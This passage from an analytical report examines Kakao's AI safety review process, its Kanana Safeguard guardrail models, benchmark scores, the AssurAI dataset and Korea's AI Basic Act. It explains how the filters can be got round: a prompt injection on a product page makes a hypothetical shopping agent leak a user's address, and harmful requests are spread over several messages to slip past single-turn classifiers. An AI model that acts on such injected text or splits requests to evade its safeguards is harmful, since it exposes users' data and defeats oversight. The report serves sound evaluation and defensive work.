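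It is unclear from the summary which services miss the full review. Kim's remark fits the published rules well if they are mostly internal tools and minor updates, but it conflicts with the requirement for ERM Committee approval if some are new public services. Kim may also have been describing a strain on the process without meaning that any particular service had skipped it.

Advance guidelines are a reasonable response to limited staff. A rule that every agent must ask before paying could prevent the membership problem in dozens of services without a reviewer looking at any of them. Teams can also read guidelines before they build the wrong thing. Guidelines work less well when the team does not see the problem. A developer who never thought of a seller bundling a membership with headphones would probably answer confidently on the checklist that the service prevents unwanted purchases,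 while an outside reviewer might find the mistake quickly.

Kakao made a training video that covers the ethical guideline, the checklist and the internal-use policy, and planned to roll it out across the group from the first half of 2025. Asia Business Daily reported that Kakao encouraged affiliates to use such a video, but gave no figures for how many employees had watched it.

Kakao should probably accept lighter reviews for some services and publish a rule for which ones qualify. Any service that can spend money, give health advice or attract many children could require the full procedure, whatever its size. The screening step in the new checklist would be a natural place to apply this rule.

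The account of the review in Kakao's 2024 ESG report does not include how many services Kakao has reviewed, delayed or refused. Those counts would show more about coverage than another description of the process. Press coverage of two later publications does not include them either, though the full reports may contain more. Lee highlighted the guardrail model in the sustainability report covering 2025, and Asia Business Daily described governance, training and the child protection checklist in the 2025 technology ethics report. Kakao did count 40 technology ethics activities by ten affiliates in 2024, but an activity could be a training course or a publication, so the total is a poor measure of reviews.

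An independent committee evaluates the compliance systems of Kakao companies. Digital Today (2026) reported that the committee found improvement in its second evaluation, which looked at board and management involvement, the work of compliance teams and the adoption of the group's compliance system. Those criteria could reveal a company that ignores its own rules, but they do not measure how many AI services went through review. The committee said it would look at technology ethics next.

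Kakao could probably produce useful figures easily. It reported 5,472 accessibility improvements across 44 services in 2024, and Ha said that it records whether AI ethics measures are carried out and shares this with outside bodies. It could report how many AI services it launched, how many had a full review, and how many of those had to change something important before release. These figures would be more useful than a count of refusals alone, which would be hard to interpret because a team can keep changing a service until AI Safety accepts it.

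## What tests and outside checks show

Outsiders can test some of the technology behind Kakao's review process, though they cannot observe the process itself. Anyone can download Kakao's guardrail models and a large Korean safety dataset that Kakao helped build. A government institute has also evaluated one of Kakao's language models.

### How the guardrail models divide the work

In May 2025, Kakao released three guardrail models under a licence that lets other companies use and change them (Kakao, 2025). Kakao explains in *AI's self-protection system* that a single model would have been less accurate, since recognising sexual content and recognising an attack on the system are different problems.

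| Model | Reads | Looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | User prompts and AI responses | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | User prompts | Questions unsuitable for minors; requests for medical, legal or investment advice; requests involving personal information or intellectual property |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | User prompts | Attempts to override an AI's instructions or make it reveal them |

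Some requests are risky whatever the AI replies, but for others the risk depends on the reply. If a user asks whether to disinfect a cut with soju, a Korean spirit, Siren flags the question immediately because a wrong answer could injure someone. If a user asks how to steal from a friend, Kanana Safeguard can check the answer as well as the question, and it should pass a refusal but flag instructions.

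Kakao also considered cost in the design. It uses models with 8 billion parameters for complex judgements and one with 2.1 billion for simpler ones, and each returns a single label without an explanation. This makes them fast enough to screen live conversations.

Kakao judged that blocking harmless prompts was worse than missing some malicious ones, so at launch it tuned the Prompt model to raise few false alarms. It relied on Kanana Safeguard to catch harmful responses to any attacks that got through.

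That is a reasonable choice for a chatbot. If an attack gets the chatbot to explain a crime, Kanana Safeguard can check the reply for that explanation. It is a much weaker defence for the hypothetical shopping agent. If a prompt injection on a product page makes the agent leak the user's address, its reply might be only "Your headphones are on the way", which fits none of the seven harmful categories. Kakao could run product pages through the Prompt model, but it describes that model as a filter for user input.

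Kakao warns that "SAFE" only means a message fell outside the listed categories. Featherless AI, a company that hosts the model, says in its summary *Kanana Safeguard 8B* that the model also cannot consider earlier turns in a conversation. A user could therefore spread a harmful request over several messages that look fine individually. An agent's actions are even harder to judge this way because many of them never appear in a message.

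In November 2025, Kakao said it was using Kanana Safeguard across its major AI services, but its press release did not name the services. In June 2026, Kakao agreed to put the model and other safety tools on KT Cloud's AI platform (Kakao, 2026). Shin (2026) reported in *KTCorporation Partners with Kakao on AI Safety… Targets Public and Financial Sectors* that the first customers would be in the public and financial sectors. Outside customers will probably give Kakao useful reports of mistakes, especially in areas its own services don't cover.

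### How accurate is Kanana Safeguard?

Kakao measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that a model flags). According to Featherless AI, Kanana Safeguard scored 0.946 out of 1 on Kakao's internal Korean test set, higher than Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's GPT-4o. If its precision and recall were equal, Kanana Safeguard would miss about 54 of every 1,000 harmful messages.

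Kakao wrote most of the training data and the test itself, so the result could partly reflect similarities between the two. The test has four difficulty levels, from core items that a model must pass to long or error-filled sentences. A single F1 score does not show whether the model missed core items or the hardest sentences.

In *Content Binary Guard*, the South Korean telecoms company KT tested Kanana Safeguard on its own dataset, using F1 scores out of 100. It tested both complete texts and texts arriving in pieces, which is closer to how a chatbot's answer appears on screen.

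| Model | Complete text | Text arriving in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| KT's Content Binary Guard 8B | 98.38 | 98.36 |
| Kanana Safeguard 8B | 93.45 | 90.38 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.05 | 85.64 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 63.79 | 52.61 |

As expected, KT's model did best on KT's own data. But KT had no obvious reason to favor Kakao's model, so that model's score of 93.45 is decent support for Kakao's claim that it works well in Korean. The lower score on partial text matters if a service shows answers as it generates them.

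A model with a low average error rate can still raise many false alarms. KT reported an average error rate of 6.27% for Kanana Safeguard on complete texts. This is the average of two rates: the share of harmful texts the model missed and the share of harmless texts it flagged. If both rates were 6.27% and a service had a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, the model would catch about 937 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 62,600 harmless ones. Kakao could tune the model to raise fewer false alarms, but the model would then miss more harmful messages.

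Another rival developer, Marker-Inc-Korea, reported less favourable results in *K-SafeGuard*, with lower F1 scores for Kanana Safeguard on benchmarks translated into Korean. Translated prompts may be unfair to a model built for native Korean, though they could also expose weaknesses that Kakao's own test misses. Marker-Inc-Korea also argues that Korean guardrails often block harmless idioms, such as *mayak gimbap* ("drug gimbap"), which means the rice rolls are addictively good.

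None of these tests covers agents. *SafePro* (2026) tested instructions for professional agents on two leading guardrail models from other developers, which detected only 50.5% and 10.9% of the unsafe ones. Kanana Safeguard might do better or worse, but a high score on chat messages is a poor reason to trust it with agent tasks.

The scores apply to one safeguard that staff can choose at the mitigation step of Kakao ASI. They are fairly good evidence that Kakao can build a filter for harmful Korean conversation, but they do not show whether the AI Safety department finds the right risks or whether anyone delays a product when it finds them.

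### AssurAI, a Korean safety dataset

AssurAI is a set of 11,480 test items for generative AI, which Kakao built with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the university KAIST and others. Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssurAI* that safety tests written for English speakers miss risks specific to Korean language and society. Kim Kyung-hoon and two other Kakao employees are among the paper's authors.

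The team started from two international lists of AI risks and chose 35 that were relevant to Korea and practical to test. They grouped these into six categories:

- harmful and violent content
- interpersonal harm, such as harassment and hate speech
- sensitive and adult content
- misinformation and manipulation
- illegal and unethical activities
- socioeconomic and cognitive risks

The last category includes overreliance on AI and loss of autonomy, which closely match Kakao's principle of user autonomy. A single answer can show whether a model encourages dependence, but not whether someone becomes dependent over six months.

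Experts wrote the first 10% of the items by hand, and trained crowd workers wrote the rest using these as examples. Three people labelled each item independently, and a panel of experts looked for errors, bias and unsuitable wording. The process is careful, but the main text of the paper does not report how often the three labellers agreed. That figure would help readers judge how much a model's score depends on personal views of what counts as harmful.

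About 83% of the items are text, and the rest involve images, video and audio. Some are simple questions, some ask the model to play a role, and others gradually steer the conversation towards a risky subject. The dataset is uneven by design, with 1,000 items on discrimination and 900 on privacy, so a simple average over all items gives those subjects more weight.

Lim and colleagues tested four text models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score each response from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). The average scores were 3.90 for EXAONE 3.5, 3.87 for Qwen 2.5, 3.79 for Mistral and 3.30 for Llama 3.1. The gap between Llama and the others was statistically significant. This suggests the dataset can distinguish between models, which was the purpose of the experiment.

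The results for video are weaker evidence. The researchers tested Google's Veo 2.0 and had an AI model judge one frame from each video, so the model could miss harmful content in the movement or the order of scenes. Veo averaged 4.06 on simple requests but only 2.44 on role-playing prompts, though that group had just 16 scored videos. Kakao has good reason to improve this part of the dataset because it has its own AI video product.

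Kakao's role was to try the dataset on commercial models and use the results to help build it. The paper reports no scores for Kakao models, but Kakao published scores for two of its own nine months later.

### From manual scoring to an evaluation platform

Kakao replaced its manual scoring with a platform it provisionally calls the Kakao AI Safety Evaluation Platform. 박 described two evaluation datasets: AssurAI and one that Kakao designed around its own services and Korean society.

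The two datasets complement each other. Anyone can use AssurAI to check Kakao's results, but developers can also train a model on it, deliberately or by accident. Questions in a private dataset are less likely to leak into training, though outsiders cannot check the results.

In August 2026, Kakao published results from the platform for two small language models. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* reported the overall scores on AssurAI's 9,560 text items:

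| Kakao model | Score | Google's Gemma | Alibaba's Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Kanana-2-3B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kakao compared each model with rivals of a similar size. The lead over Qwen is clear. The smaller model leads Gemma by only 0.02. With this many test items, that gap is probably not due to chance, but a different scoring method could easily reverse it. An overall lead may also not hold in every category. Open Source For You reported that the 1.3B model led in the crime and illegal activity category, while the 3B model beat its rivals in two categories, sexual content and child protection, and rights violations.

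It is harder to say whether 0.70 is good, because the coverage does not explain the scale or connect it to Kakao's low, moderate and high ratings. If it means that 70% of responses were safe, then about 2,900 were not, and some of those might be serious. The model could therefore be too risky for a particular service even if it is safer than its competitors.

An AI model scored the responses this time. Automated scoring lets Kakao test every new version with the same questions and quickly see whether an update made something worse. But a judge model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, while human reviewers may disagree, which can reveal mistakes. Kakao should keep having people score a random sample, particularly on subjects such as suicide, where a subtle mistake could be serious.

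Kim Kyung-hoon described the exercise as checking the models' safety in advance, but Kakao released the models on 28 July and announced the results on 18 August. It may have run the tests before the release and published the results later. Kakao says it will expand safety tests before release to all the models it develops and makes public. That would be an improvement if it published the test dates as well as the scores.

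According to 박, the teams that build models and services can use the platform's results as indicators, and Kakao keeps the logs to guide its wider decisions. The results seem to be advisory rather than a standard that models must meet. The platform could still become the best evidence about how Kakao ASI works, because its logs could show how a model's score changed after AI Safety asked for a fix. Kakao also plans to extend the platform to the risks of agents.

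### The AI Safety Institute's evaluation

Kakao has agreed to evaluate its AI services and technology jointly with the government-backed Korea AI Safety Institute. In *AI Safety Assessment*, the institute describes its job as evaluating risks that need to be managed nationally, such as models that could evade human oversight or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Kakao still needs its own tests for smaller problems such as unwanted memberships.

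In the main published result, dated 29 December 2025, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3 on various safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026) named the evaluators as the science ministry, the institute and TTA.

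This evaluation is better evidence than Kakao's own scores because the company did not run it alone, but it is still limited. The two foreign models dated from 2024, and TTA had worked with Kakao on AssurAI. The evaluators also tested a model rather than a finished service, so the result cannot show how a service behaves with real users, permissions and payment tools.

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that the institute had evaluated 42 released models by August 2026 but had published results only for Kakao's Kanana. Kakao therefore has more public outside evidence than the other companies whose models were evaluated. However, one favourable result out of 42 gives readers little to compare, and the institute would help them more if it routinely published bad results too. Money Today also found that South Korea had no official system for evaluating models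 before release, so Kakao cannot rely on the government to catch problems by then.

### An adviser from the institute

Kakao announced a panel of seven outside advisers on 30 July 2026. *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026) lists the members as five professors, the director of UNICEF's L&D Center, and Kim Myung-ju, director of the AI Safety Institute. The panel first met in June and later helped draw up SPIRIT.

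This gives Kim Myung-ju two roles that can conflict, because Kim helps Kakao write its rules and also directs the institute that evaluates Kakao's technology. If an evaluation showed that the rules had missed something important, Kim would have a reason to defend them. The institute might also find it harder to criticise a company its director advises, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

The arrangement also has advantages. An evaluator who has seen how agents fail can warn Kakao before it builds a product, when problems are easier to fix. Kakao can tell the institute which tests are practical for a messenger used by millions of people, which the institute might not learn from occasional evaluations. Few people in South Korea may have the right experience, so excluding the institute's staff could make the panel less useful.

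The December 2025 evaluation took place before the panel existed, so this conflict could not have affected its result, but it could affect later evaluations. The simplest solution would be for Kim Myung-ju to stay out of any decision about testing Kakao or publishing the results, and for the institute to announce that rule. Kakao could also disclose whether it pays its advisers.

Kakao has promised to make the panel's activities public. The panel's main objections and Kakao's responses would be valuable, though a list of meetings would not be much use. Coverage of SPIRIT includes neither objections nor responses. The advisers' check against existing norms, which 최 reported, was a review of documents and doesn't cover how Kakao's services behave.

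### What the law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. According to *Corporate Governance 2026* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it is the main legal framework for generative and high-impact AI, and covers transparency, safety, risk management, user protection and human oversight. The duties matter most for systems that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. A lending model at Kakao's banking affiliate would more likely be one of these systems than an agent that finds headphones.

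The clearest duty for Kakao's generative services is transparency. The company has given its staff an AI transparency guideline that emphasises telling users in advance that a service uses AI and labelling its output. 방 (2026), in *마크애니, AI 기본법 대응 돕는다…‘C2PA 패키지’ 지속 지원*, reported that the AI Basic Act requires generative AI output to be marked.

Kakao has built a technical control for this duty into Kanana Template, which makes AI videos from photos people exchange in KakaoTalk. Since September 2026, Kakao has marked these videos with SynthID, Google DeepMind's system for adding an invisible watermark to AI-generated content. The watermark can remain in a video when someone shares it, which lets software detect it later. Viewers cannot see the watermark, so Kakao still has to tell users in some other way that AI made the video.

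A reviewer can test the watermark directly by making 100 videos and counting how many carry it, then cropping and compressing the videos and counting again. Kakao's announcement of the watermark, as 박 reported it, included no such test.

The legal duty also has a gap that matters for a messenger company like Kakao. In a ZDNet Korea article, 홍 (2026) reported a lawyer's warning that the Act requires AI businesses to label output but does not cover the platforms where it spreads. If someone makes a fake video with another company's tool and sends it through KakaoTalk, the tool's provider must label it. The lawyer called for a separate law to cover platforms.

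Kakao already goes further in shopping, where it and Naver have rules for sellers on labelling AI-generated content. 현 (2026) reported in Electronic Times that the companies had relaxed their policies by August 2026, for example by exempting simple photo editing. That seems sensible, since shoppers would soon learn to ignore labels if every brightened photo had one.

Much of Kakao ASI remains voluntary. Park and colleagues write that Korean law does not generally require companies to have a dedicated AI committee or a special system for board oversight of AI. Kakao also chose to appoint its advisory panel and release its guardrail models. It could weaken these arrangements without necessarily breaking the Act, although it would still have to meet any specific legal duties.

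박수형 (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea that Kim Kyung-hoon presented Kanana Safeguard in August 2026 at a meeting of the broadcasting, media and communications regulator's council on protecting AI users. The council discussed how to divide responsibility between companies and the government. It did not assess Kakao's services, so the presentation is not evidence that the regulator considers them safe.

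Voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences. According to Park and colleagues, directors may be liable for failing to set up or oversee adequate controls for AI risks, and a company may be liable for misstating those risks to investors. Kakao therefore has a legal as well as an ethical reason to make sure its public account of Kakao ASI matches what its staff do.
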